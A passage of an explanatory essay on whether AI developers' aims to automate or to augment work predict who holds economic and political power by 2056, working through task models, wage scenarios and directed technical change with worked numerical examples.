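# Whether AI developers' intent to automate or to augment work predicts who holds power in the long run

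## The question and the terms it uses

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) aim for what economists call automation, in which machines take over tasks that people perform now. Others aim for augmentation, in which tools make people more capable at tasks they still perform, so that employers keep needing them. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argued in *The Turing Trap* that workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, in politics as well as at work, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. If he is right, developers' current aims could be an early sign of how widely a society will share power a few decades later.

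Two young companies state the opposing aims starkly. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduces a firm meant to help bring about "the full automation of the economy". It measures the firm's potential market by workers' total earnings, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Workshop Labs aims to keep people irreplaceable. In *Technocalvinism*, its co-founder Drago describes the product as AI models that each learn from one person's data and act only for that person.

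The question is whether someone in 2026 could better forecast who will hold power in 2056 by knowing whether most AI developers aim to automate work or to augment it. The answer depends a good deal on what these words mean, and several of them are ambiguous.

### One job, three tools

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. An aircraft mechanic, for example, inspects the plane, reads the fault data, works out which part has failed, replaces it and fills in the paperwork. About 161,000 people in the United States did this work in 2024, at a median pay of $79,000. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses the job to show how differently three hypothetical AI tools with the same purpose can affect the same worker.

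The Aviation Maintenance Automator combines cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat with software that directs the wearer step by step. It makes the work so easy that an airline can hire people with no special training. The machine does the diagnosis, which is the part of the job that took years to learn, so pay falls. This is automation even though a person still works on the aircraft, so the presence of a human alongside an AI system is not enough to show whether the system automates or augments the work.

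A trained mechanic uploads measurements, photographs and notes to the AMT Assistant (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for these mechanics), which suggests what to test and how to carry out the repair. Mechanics can now handle rare faults that they could not handle before. This is mostly rather than purely augmentation, because the software also completes the paperwork and lets novices compete for work that only experienced colleagues could do before.

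AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a trade that hardly anyone works in yet. Here the technology creates new work for people, which economists call new task creation. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five categories of technology, and this is the only one they consider unambiguously good for workers.

A developer's stated aim is what it publicly says its technology is for. Its revealed orientation is the aim that an observer can infer from what it builds, sells and rewards. The two can differ. For example, a developer might advertise an assistant for mechanics but pay its sales staff a bonus for every mechanic's job that a customer cuts. Its stated aim would be augmentation, but its revealed orientation would be automation. An airline that buys the assistant is the deployer, the firm or person who decides how to use the developer's model, and it may have its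 own plans.

### What "concentrated power" could mean

Power concentration means that a small number of people or organisations come to control most economic, political or military decisions. The term covers at least three conditions, each of which can exist without the others: market power, ownership of income and political control.

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices and terms without losing its customers to rivals. Economists often gauge it by how far prices exceed costs, or by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. If four suppliers of maintenance software hold 25 percent each, the sum is 2,500. If one holds 70 percent and the others hold 10 percent each, it is 5,200. Deciding what counts as the market is harder than calculating the sum, particularly when one company rents the underlying model to all four suppliers.

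Ownership of income concerns who gets the proceeds of production. The usual starting point is the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period (*Labor share of output has declined since 1947*, 2017). The Bureau reported a record low of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Its index of the labour share fell a further 0.7 percent in the third quarter (*Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

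Workers' share of income depends on which total it is measured against. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in producing the country's output. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026) points out that the rest need not all go to owners of capital. Some of it covers taxes on production and the wear of buildings and machines, and some is what self-employed people earn by their own work.

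Sources disagree even on the trend in the US labour share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, describes the share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Acemoglu and colleagues report a fall from 58 to 52 percent of national income between 1981 and 2016. That fall predates today's AI models, so a low labour share in 2026 cannot by itself be attributed to AI, let alone to developers' intentions.

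The labour share also doesn't measure who owns the capital. If every household held an equal stake in the robots, a society with a labour share of 20 percent could still be fairly equal. Tracking ownership therefore requires a second number, such as the fraction of all wealth that the richest 1 percent hold.

Political control is the ability to make or block the decisions of a state, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can have experts rate the fairness of elections and the independence of courts, or check whether laws change when majority opinion does. They can also ask how many people a government needs on its side to collect taxes and command an army, which is probably the measure closest to what people fear from AI. None of these measures has an agreed unit.

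Ownership and control can diverge even within the economy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes larger pools of capital from more concentrated decisions over capital. For example, millions of retired mechanics may own a pension fund while a handful of managers vote its shares. Similarly, a company could sell only augmenting tools, leave every mechanic better paid, and still become the only supplier on which all airlines depend. Market power would then concentrate even though workers' incomes held up. Forecasters therefore need to specify which kind of power they are predicting.

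### Four links from aim to power

For a developer's aim to shape who holds power by way of its effect on workers, four things have to happen in order. In the mechanic's case they look like this:

1. **Aim to product.** A developer that wants to help mechanics actually builds something like the Assistant, and does not drift towards the Automator because airlines will pay more for it.
2. **Product to use.** The airline gives the Assistant to trained mechanics so that they can take on harder faults. It does not treat the tool as a reason to hire novices for less.
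3. **Use to workers' position.** The mechanics' pay, security and ability to bargain change as a result.
4. **Workers' position to power.** Changes of this kind, across millions of workers in many trades, alter who owns the economy and who governs.

Several companies may stand between a developer's aim and a finished tool. Mechanize, for example, builds simulated workplaces in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives grades. It sells these to the leading AI labs, not to companies such as airlines, and the labs use the grades to train their models. A lab that talks only of augmentation can therefore buy training material from a company that wants to automate everything, which leaves open whose aim a forecaster should look at.

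Two products illustrate why it can be hard to infer a product's use from its technology. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that advises cleaners and other low-paid workers on their tasks. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. Amazon uses the Amazon Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products differ little technically, and say the difference lies in "intention rather than technology".

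The comparison counts in favour of intent, but it cannot separate a developer's intention from a deployer's, because Amazon both provides the app and decides how to use it. Acemoglu and colleagues also allow that employers may come to find Empowerment Companion more profitable when they use it for monitoring and control, as Amazon uses Flex. The three economists want developers to change direction, but they say they have no way to forecast which model will win. That uncertainty concerns only the second of the four steps.

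Brynjolfsson gives the reason for expecting workers' position to affect who holds power in the long run. A fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but people whose work nobody needed would be badly placed to resist if those in control later decided to stop sharing.

### What "predicts" requires

A developer's aim predicts who holds power only if it adds information to what a forecaster would already know, which includes at least the developer's technical capability, its funding and the competition it faces. Many things correlate with an outcome without adding such information.

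An invented example shows how an aim can seem informative but fail this test. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relation, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one, with negative values when one rises as the other falls. Suppose that, across many developers, having an automating aim correlates at 0.3 with the number of workers their products displace. Suppose also that capability correlates at 0.5 with displacement, and at 0.6 with an automating aim because the most capable developers happen to be the ones that talk about automating everything. Capability alone would then produce a correlation between aim and displacement of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is all of the observed correlation. A simple linear forecast that already includes a developer's capability would therefore gain nothing from adding its aim.

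Now take the opposite case and be generous. Assume the aim does carry information of its own, and that each of the four links is fairly strong, with a correlation of 0.6. Assume too that the relations are linear and that each step acts only through the one before it: the aim affects use only by way of the product, and so on. The correlation from end to end is then the product of the four:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

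These figures are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A correlation of 0.13 across all four links accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the outcome. If the variables are normally distributed, a forecaster who guesses that a case above average on the first variable is also above average on the last would be right about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Across a single link with a correlation of 0.6, the same guess would be right about 70 times in 100.

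One weak link also greatly weakens the whole chain. Four links at 0.9 multiply to 0.66, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the result is 0.07. So a convincing study of how developers' aims shape their products, or of how automation affects wages, cannot establish the long-run claim if another link is very weak.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this arithmetic. One is that a developer's aims may also affect power in ways that bypass the intermediate steps. A company that grew rich by automating work could spend the money on lobbying and gain political influence that doesn't depend on the mechanics' bargaining position. Such effects can make the overall relation between aims and power stronger than 0.13, or cancel it.

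The other problem, that the links concern different kinds of things, seems more serious. Researchers can compare aims and products across developers, uses across firms, and wages across occupations. But political control belongs to whole countries, and there is only one world history between now and 2056, so researchers cannot compute a correlation across developers for an outcome that all developers share. The long-run claim therefore has to be about the industry's overall mix of aims. One company's aim might predict its own products very well without changing that mix or anything that follows from it.

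There are three competing answers to the question. The first is that intent matters. Drago argues that people can steer which technologies arrive first, and that developers who set out to build augmenting AI may make it competitive. The second is that competition overrides intent. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to replace workers entirely will come no matter who builds it, so a developer can choose only whether to speed it up. The third is that ownership matters more than whether developers aim to automate or augment work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) attributes the distribution of AI's gains to conditions such as ownership, market competition, taxation and collective bargaining, which a developer's intentions do not determine.

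The first two answers come from people with a commercial interest in them, though that doesn't make either answer wrong. Drago's company is building the augmenting alternative, and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

No study appears to have traced developers' stated aims through to who later held power. For today's AI, no study could have, because the long-run outcomes have not happened yet. Even developers' current efforts are poorly measured. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that a great deal of current AI effort goes into automation, but they base this on anecdotal evidence and note that no authoritative estimates exist.

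## What task models say about automation, augmentation and wages

Economists mostly use task models to work out how automation affects workers. A forecaster could not infer those effects from even a precise measure of how much AI effort goes into automation. Task models derive pay from how people and machines divide up tasks. They link firms' use of a technology to workers' position, but leave out developers' aims and politics.

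### A threshold between people and machines

We can line up every task in the economy from left to right, starting with those that machines do best compared with people. Adding up invoices might be near the left end, and calming a frightened passenger near the right. Machines do every task to the left of some threshold, because they are cheaper than people for those tasks, and people do the rest. Automation moves the threshold to the right.

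Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use a task model to separate three effects of technology on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for the tasks people still do, as cheaper production makes the economy richer. The reinstatement effect is the demand created when technology leads to new tasks in which people have the advantage.

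In the simplest case, the economy has 100 tasks and buyers spend the same total amount on each, however cheap it becomes. The labour share is then just the percentage of tasks that people do, and

total wages = labour share × output.

Suppose people do 65 of 100 tasks and labour's share of output equals its share of tasks. If output is 100, total wages are 65. Machines then take over 10 of the tasks people did, and the labour share falls to 55 percent. Total wages fall to 55 if output stays at 100, and to about 58 if output rises by 5 percent. Output has to rise by about 18 percent, to 65 / 0.55 ≈ 118, for total wages to stay at 65. If it rises by 30 percent, total wages increase to 71.5.

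The displacement is 10 points whether machines are slightly or much cheaper than people. Only the productivity effect depends on the size of the saving. Automation that saves little is therefore the worst kind for workers, because it displaces them from just as many tasks with a smaller productivity gain to offset the loss.

How much output rises also depends on how easily the economy can add machines. Suppose that, at the prices before the change, machines can do the 10 tasks for half what people cost. If nobody can build more machines, firms spread the existing ones over more tasks and the rent on machines goes up. Output rises by about 5 percent and total wages fall by 11 percent. If firms can get as many machines as they like at an unchanged rent, the stock of machines grows by 72 percent, output by 34 percent and total wages by 13 percent. The labour share drops to 55 percent in both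 cases.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out a second, quite general result in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. If the return to capital doesn't change, competition passes the whole productivity gain on to wages, so average pay cannot fall. But if capital is slow to expand, the owners of scarce machines collect more rent, and average pay can fall. The same automating product could therefore raise or lower wages depending on how quickly capital expands, which its developer does not control.

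### Better tools and new tasks

A tool could instead make people 10 percent more productive at all 65 of their tasks without moving any tasks between people and machines. The labour share would stay at 65 percent. If the stock of machines didn't change, output and total wages would both rise by about 6.4 percent (1.1^0.65 ≈ 1.064). Advocates of augmentation have this result in mind.

In task models, augmentation raises wages for workers on average, but much less reliably for the people who use the tool. Suppose aircraft mechanics become 20 percent more productive. If planes need the same number of repairs as before, airlines need 17 percent fewer hours of mechanics' work. Cheaper repairs might lead airlines to order more of them, but the increase has to be large to make up for the hours saved. Under the equal-spending assumption, it makes up for them exactly. Korinek and colleagues assume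 a weaker response, in which a 1 percent fall in a task's relative price raises the amount bought by half a percent. In that case, if pay stayed the same, airlines would still need about 9 percent fewer hours. The mechanics would have to accept lower pay, or some would have to find other work, although nobody automated any of their tasks.

New tasks raise the labour share. Suppose the economy in which people do 55 tasks and machines do 45 gains 10 tasks at the right-hand end of the line, where people have the advantage. In the standard version of the model, 10 old machine tasks become obsolete at the same time, so the total stays at 100. People again do 65 tasks, and the labour share returns to 65 percent. If output had grown to 110 by then, total wages would rise from 60.5 to 71.5, before counting any output that the new tasks add.

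The assumption about obsolete tasks makes a large difference. If all the old tasks remained, people would do 65 of 110, or 59 percent, and getting back to 65 percent would take about 29 new tasks rather than 10. New tasks raise people's share in both cases, and Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that they always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Automation and better tools are not guaranteed to do both.

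### Five categories, and only one sure winner

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* uses this logic to sort technologies into five groups. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The examples below combine their electrical tools with three hypothetical tools they describe for aircraft mechanics.

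| Category | Example | Labour share | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Roughly unchanged | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Roughly unchanged | Could rise or fall |
| Automating | The Automator, which tells an untrained person what to do | Falls | Falls for trained mechanics |
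| Expertise-levelling | The Assistant, when novices use it for experts' work | Could rise or fall | Rises for novices, may fall for experts |
| New task-creating | Liftoff, which trains mechanics for spacecraft | Rises | Rises |

The scarcity of qualified workers explains most of the last column. Air traffic controllers in the United States earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, though both jobs protect people from collisions. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas controllers need years of training. A technology that let anyone direct aircraft would remove the reason for controllers' high pay, even though the work would be just as important.

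The Assistant's developer could sincerely want to help every mechanic and still lower the pay of some. The Assistant's help with rare faults makes experienced mechanics more valuable, but it also equips novices to compete with them. Whether experienced mechanics' pay rises or falls depends on how many novices there are and how many repairs airlines want.

Liftoff avoids the problem because its trade has almost no incumbents to undercut. That condition is hard to meet, and it is temporary. Once today's trainees are established, an improved Liftoff that trained newcomers faster would threaten them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this but say it worries them less.

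New jobs do not always involve new tasks in the relevant sense. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these closer to more of the same work than to new tasks because the skills they required were already plentiful, which is also why the pay was low.

The categories can also overlap. A somewhat better machine makes people more productive if it is used only for tasks that machines already do. But if machines improve at all tasks at once, some tasks that people now do more cheaply than machines become cheaper to automate. A company that only meant to improve existing equipment could therefore cause automation.

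An intent to augment can therefore mean several different things. Most products that a developer would call augmenting are labour-augmenting or expertise-levelling, and these could raise or lower pay. To raise wages reliably, a developer has to create new work that requires scarce skill, and very few stated aims are that specific.

### Gans's objection: valuable to whom?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker technology contradicts itself, because it includes both expanding workers' capabilities and making their expertise more valuable. Expanding capabilities lets more people do a task, whereas expertise usually becomes more valuable when fewer people can do it. A technology that greatly expands capabilities will therefore tend to make expertise less valuable.

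Gans uses schooling as a comparison. When few people could read and write, those who could earned a premium, and universal education removed it. Under the five categories, education is an expertise-levelling technology with ambiguous effects on workers, but Gans doubts that anyone, including Acemoglu and colleagues, would call it anything other than good for them.

The comparison is a strong objection, but more to the label than to the model. Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly state that a technology can fail their test and still be desirable. They claim that expertise-levelling produces losers as well as winners, which was also true of mass literacy. Gans does show that "good for workers" has no single meaning when workers compete with each other. A forecaster needs to know whether a tool raises the pay of the people who use it, the pay of the median worker, or the total that goes to labour.

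Gans also argues that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI tool that would diagnose what each pupil finds difficult and suggest how to regroup the class. They expect it to make teachers more effective and perhaps lead schools to hire more of them. Gans points out that it might equally let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, adds the example of cash machines. They looked like a threat to bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

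This is evidence against predicting a particular tool's effects from its developer's aim, but it is weaker evidence against predicting the effects of a change in aims across the industry. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Similarly, a shift of many developers towards automation might have a fairly predictable effect on the labour share even if nobody could classify each product correctly. The AEI post is too confident that higher productivity will eventually lead to higher wages. In the task model, whether wages rise depends on how quickly capital expands and on people keeping some tasks.

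According to both Gans and the AEI post, advocates of steering AI should first identify a market failure, meaning a reason firms would build too little of the better kind of AI. That question concerns what developers find profitable to build, and it doesn't affect how wages are calculated in task models.

### Automation for one worker, augmentation for another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating a rare skill can augment everybody who lacks it. They are replying to Brynjolfsson's warning about machines that imitate people.

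Their model has a job with two necessary tasks. For a taxi driver, these are finding the way and driving. Only a few workers are good at the first, while everyone can do the second. Without AI, firms hire only the skilled workers, each of whom does both tasks. The rest earn what they can by working for themselves.

Some invented numbers show how automating navigation could help. Let there be one skilled worker for every two others, and give each worker two hours. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each task produces 1 unit of output and might earn up to 1. The other two earn 0.4 each on their own. Now an AI system takes over the skilled task, so all three people can spend both hours on the ordinary one. Splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes 40 percent of potential output, and the AI costs 30 percent of what remains. Each person's two hours are then worth

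2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84.

If firms compete for workers, each of the three earns 0.84. The two unskilled workers' pay more than doubles, and total pay rises from at most 1.8 to 2.52. The skilled worker may lose 0.16, since Agrawal and colleagues assume that the whole sector switches to the new arrangement.

Without unskilled workers, the result reverses and becomes Brynjolfsson's trap. If everyone has the rare skill, adopting the AI cuts a worker's pay from as much as 1 to 0.84, and nobody gains to offset the loss. The technology and the engineers' intentions are the same in both versions, and only the mix of workers differs. Firms may be able to lower pay without adopting the system, because the option of using it already weakens skilled workers' bargaining position.

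The real example behind the model is the London taxi trade. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets called the Knowledge, and most study three or four years for it. Digital maps now give the same ability to anyone with a phone. By combining maps with an app that matches drivers and passengers, Uber and Lyft opened the work to almost anyone with a car.

Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the same change in the United States and decline to call it pro-worker. They count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text puts the rise at around 60 percent, but these counts imply 170 percent.) Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Relative to that average, a typical driver's income fell by 18 percent, while drivers' combined income rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level. These numbers fit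 both readings of the case. The established drivers lost, and a much larger number of newcomers took work they presumably preferred to their alternatives. The rise in combined income overstates the gain, because some of it only replaced what the newcomers would have earned elsewhere.

Agrawal and colleagues also give the example of computers and the internet, which fit a common definition of augmentation because they did things that people could not do. But these technologies mainly complemented educated workers who were already well paid, and computers also displaced people in clerical and routine work. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a technology's distributional effects depend on whose skills it replaces and whose it complements, and that the engineer's goal might be irrelevant.

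That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They concede that many people call computerisation automation, and that it is hard to classify technologies as either automation or augmentation. If the classification is that loose, the example of computers cannot show that augmentation increases inequality, and the example of taxis cannot show that automation reduces it. They present the model as showing that their mechanism is plausible, and leave open how common it will be.

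They also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains. In the invented example, if a single supplier raised the AI's price from 30 to about 67 percent of output, each unskilled worker would again earn 0.4. The supplier would take the entire benefit, whether it had set out to replace workers or to help them.

### Automation and augmentation in the same economy

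Korinek and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to quantify these mechanisms for today's AI. Their paper, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which the AI company Anthropic runs, covers the United States up to 2030. It separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, from all other workers. The cognitive group makes up about 62 percent of workers, and in the model AI affects only their tasks. The paper presents three scenarios but doesn't assign them probabilities.

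| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of work (by task) done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work that AI automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results, compared with no AI* | | | |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
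| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the country is a third richer, but workers as a group receive almost exactly what they would have received without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of output would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI. Their model leaves out politics, so it cannot be used to predict whether anyone would make that transfer.

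The scenarios differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of automating rather than augmenting. The paper's equations can isolate it if we keep the substantial scenario's assumptions about how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it saves, and change only whether AI automates or augments. The results below assume full employment and ignore AI's small effect on innovation. They compare the paper's usual assumption, that a 1 percent rise in the rent on capital increases its supply by 3 percent, with the case in which firms can get any amount of capital at an unchanged rent.

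| | Output | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Usual capital supply* | | | |
| AI always augments | +4.6% | +4.1% | 59.7% |
| AI always automates | +10.3% | +0.8% | 54.8% |
| *Unlimited capital at the same rent* | | | |
| AI always augments | +5.0% | +5.0% | 60.0% |
| AI always automates | +12.8% | +5.4% | 56.1% |

With the usual supply of capital, the average worker earns much more under augmentation than under automation, though output grows less. With unlimited capital, wages are nearly the same and slightly higher under automation. Labour's share of income is lower under automation in both cases, so the choice between automation and augmentation predicts how income is divided more reliably than it predicts wages. If power comes from owning a large part of the economy, the industry's mix of aims is worth watching even when wages are rising.

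The assumption about capital supply can also determine whether AI raises or lowers wages within a scenario. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9 percent lower than without AI if capital supply responds slowly, and 30 percent higher if it responds without limit. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, reports that some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some also considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

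Korinek and colleagues also assume that the technology itself determines whether AI automates or augments a piece of work, and that firms take this as given. The comparison therefore shows what would follow from a different mix of automation and augmentation, but not whether developers' choices could bring one about.

### When machines can do every task

Even the extreme scenario stops well short of full automation. It runs only to 2030 and assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so construction workers and electricians keep their jobs and their wages rise sharply. To see what happens when machines can do everything, one has to extend the task model further than Korinek and colleagues do.

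If AI takes over all cognitive work, people keep all the physical tasks, and spending on every task is equal, the labour share falls from 60 percent to about 23 percent (0.6 × 0.376). Output would have to grow to nearly 2.7 times its former level for total wages to hold steady. In practice, workers might do better than this for a while. If the economy can't easily replace physical work with more cognitive work, the physical tasks become a bottleneck and buyers spend a growing share of their money on them, which is why electricians do so well in the extreme scenario.

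The bottleneck lasts only until machines can do those tasks too. Once they can, nobody has to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If a machine can inspect an engine for $4 and a mechanic takes an hour to do it, the mechanic can earn at most $4 an hour for inspecting engines. People could still find jobs at such rates, and many goods would be cheaper, so living standards need not fall as far as pay. But as owners add more machines, labour's share of income falls towards zero. A policy paper by Anthropic cites scenarios by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which output doubles and wages collapse. Wages could rise for years while the bottleneck lasts, so rising wages would not be evidence against such an outcome.

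Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they believed AI that could exceed all human capabilities was still distant, and that it would be foolish to plan only for that future. Their case for augmentation depends on this judgement. New tasks raise wages because people do them better than machines, or at least more cheaply. If machines can do any task, they can also do the new ones as soon as they appear, and technology that creates new tasks, the only category that was sure to help workers, no longer does.

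Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, asks what roles might remain for people at that point. One possibility, even if machines are cheaper, is work that customers specifically want a person to do, such as performing music or looking after a child. Building better tools for workers would no longer be enough to keep them valuable. A developer would have to leave people some tasks that machines could do more cheaply, and its competitors would have to do the same.

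## Whether a developer's aim can survive competition

A developer that deliberately leaves some tasks to people may earn less than a rival that automates them. If customers and investors prefer the rival, the developer's aim will be of little use for predicting which products the industry ends up selling. Economists who study how developers' aims affect products usually start with what makes an invention profitable.

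### What pays inventors

According to the theory of directed technical change, inventors work on whichever kind of technology pays best. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces that determine which kind that is. The price effect draws inventors towards technologies that work with scarce inputs, because the products of those inputs sell for more. The market size effect draws them towards technologies that work with abundant inputs, because there are more users to sell to. The economist John Hicks had already argued in 1932 that a high price for an input leads inventors to look for ways to use less of it (Acemoglu, 2023, *Distorted Innovation*).

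Taxes can have the same effect as prices. Suppose an aircraft mechanic costs an airline $40 an hour. One developer sells a machine that does the same work for $30, which saves $10. Another sells a tool that lets the mechanic do 25 percent more work in an hour, which is also worth $10. If the government then adds a 15 percent payroll tax, the mechanic costs $46, so the machine saves $16 and the tool is worth $11.50. The tax has raised the reward for automating by 60 percent and for augmenting by only 15 percent, though neither developer has changed its aim.

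A developer's intent can still matter in two cases. A developer may accept a lower return to build what it believes in. Or nobody may know yet what will be profitable, in which case developers have to act on conviction. Drago describes the early history of today's AI industry in these terms. Google published the research behind current language models although secrecy might have earned it more, OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed.

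Even so, a few idealists may not change an industry's direction. In a 2023 model, Acemoglu assumes that researchers all maximise their income, so they move between two technologies until both pay equally well. Suppose this happens when 60 of 100 researchers work on automation and 40 on augmentation. If 20 of the automation researchers decided to work only on augmentation, whatever it paid, pay for augmentation would fall, and 20 researchers who care only about money would leave it for automation. The split would return to 60 and 40. It would change only if more than 40 researchers insisted on augmentation.

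A preference that all researchers share has a much larger effect. Its size depends on two quantities in the model. Path dependence, δ, measures how far past advances in a technology make further advances in it easier. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy switches between the workers who use one technology and those who use the other. If δ × σ is below 1, both technologies keep advancing, because the one that gets ahead makes its own product cheaper and so less rewarding to improve. Suppose every researcher values a dollar earned from augmentation at $1.10. The ratio of augmenting to automating technology then rises by a factor of

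1.1^(σ / (1 − δσ)).

With σ = 2 and no path dependence, a 10 percent preference puts augmenting technology 21 percent further ahead than it would have been. With δ = 0.3, the gain is about 61 percent. These values are invented. If δ × σ is above 1, one technology eventually gets all the researchers, and an early lead can decide which. A small push early on might then settle the direction, while a much larger push twenty years later would have no effect.

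So a forecaster should give more weight to what most AI researchers want than to what one company wants, especially while neither technology has a decisive lead.

### Restraint is cheap together and expensive alone

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) compares the technology a market selects with the one that would be selected by a planner who cares about workers but cannot transfer money to them directly. In its model of automation, people and machines are equally productive at every task. The market automates the share of tasks that maximises output, and a planner who gives workers enough weight automates less.

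Suppose the economy has 40 units of machinery and 60 of labour. Output peaks at 100 when machines do 40 percent of the tasks, and workers earn 60. If machines do only 30 percent, output falls by 2 percent, to about 98, but workers receive 70 percent of it, so their wages rise by 14 percent, to 68.5.

This outcome looks attractive, but competition would make it hard to sustain. Because machines are plentiful for the few tasks they do and workers are scarce for theirs, the same piece of work costs about 36 percent less when a machine does it. Any firm that automates more tasks can capture that saving, as can the developer that sells it the technology. As more firms do so, wages return to 60. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a tax could hold the economy at the planner's choice. Without a tax, firms and developers would have to forgo the 36 percent saving on every task out of good intentions alone.

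Firms may even choose technology that lowers output if it weakens their workers' position. Suppose a mechanic earns $45 an hour from an airline whose planes she knows well, and could earn only $35 elsewhere. A machine that does her work for $40 an hour saves the airline $5 but costs the economy $5, because it uses $40 of machinery to free an hour of work worth $35 elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz find that profit-maximising firms will make workers easier to replace even if that makes production somewhat less efficient. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks for which workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

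Korinek and Stiglitz still expect public-spirited developers to matter. They note that AI developers already work to avoid discrimination and bias, even where this somewhat reduces their profits, and suggest that developers could take the same care over jobs. This comparison probably overstates the effect of good intentions, because a biased product can expose its developer to lawsuits and bad publicity, while one that makes a mechanic redundant mostly increases the developer's sales.

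The later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), adds that the benefits of steering technology grow at first as it makes labour less valuable. Beyond a critical threshold they shrink, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. An augmenting aim may therefore be most useful during a transition, even if it could survive competition for longer.

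### Profit or ideology

The leading AI companies have become good at building automation software and selling it to large businesses. Acemoglu and colleagues think this makes it hard for them to change course, because tools that made their customers' staff more essential could undercut their main source of income. Start-ups that build on these companies' models or hope to sell to them face the same pressure. Tools for workers may need years of investment, while automation products are ready to sell, and some workers will not want to learn a new tool. Managers in conflict with a union may also want automation because it makes them less dependent on the union's members.

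Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, arguing that AI researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their highest goal. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that expects such systems within a few years has little reason to spend those years building tools that help people do their work.

If developers automate because customers pay more for it, a forecaster who knows the prices learns nothing more from developers' aims. But if they automate because they admire automation, their aims are already shaping products, and a change in what researchers admire would change what they build. Acemoglu's 2023 estimates of how far markets distort innovation cannot separate these two explanations. They leave out researchers' enthusiasms because it is hard to tell a fad from a sound judgement about which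 research will work.

If ideology explains developers' focus on automation, they should be passing up profitable augmenting products, and Acemoglu and colleagues believe they are. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while an augmenting tool can be useful without being infallible, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. Their evidence is again informal, though, and augmenting tools lose some of this advantage as AI systems become more reliable.

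### What happens when developers reinvest

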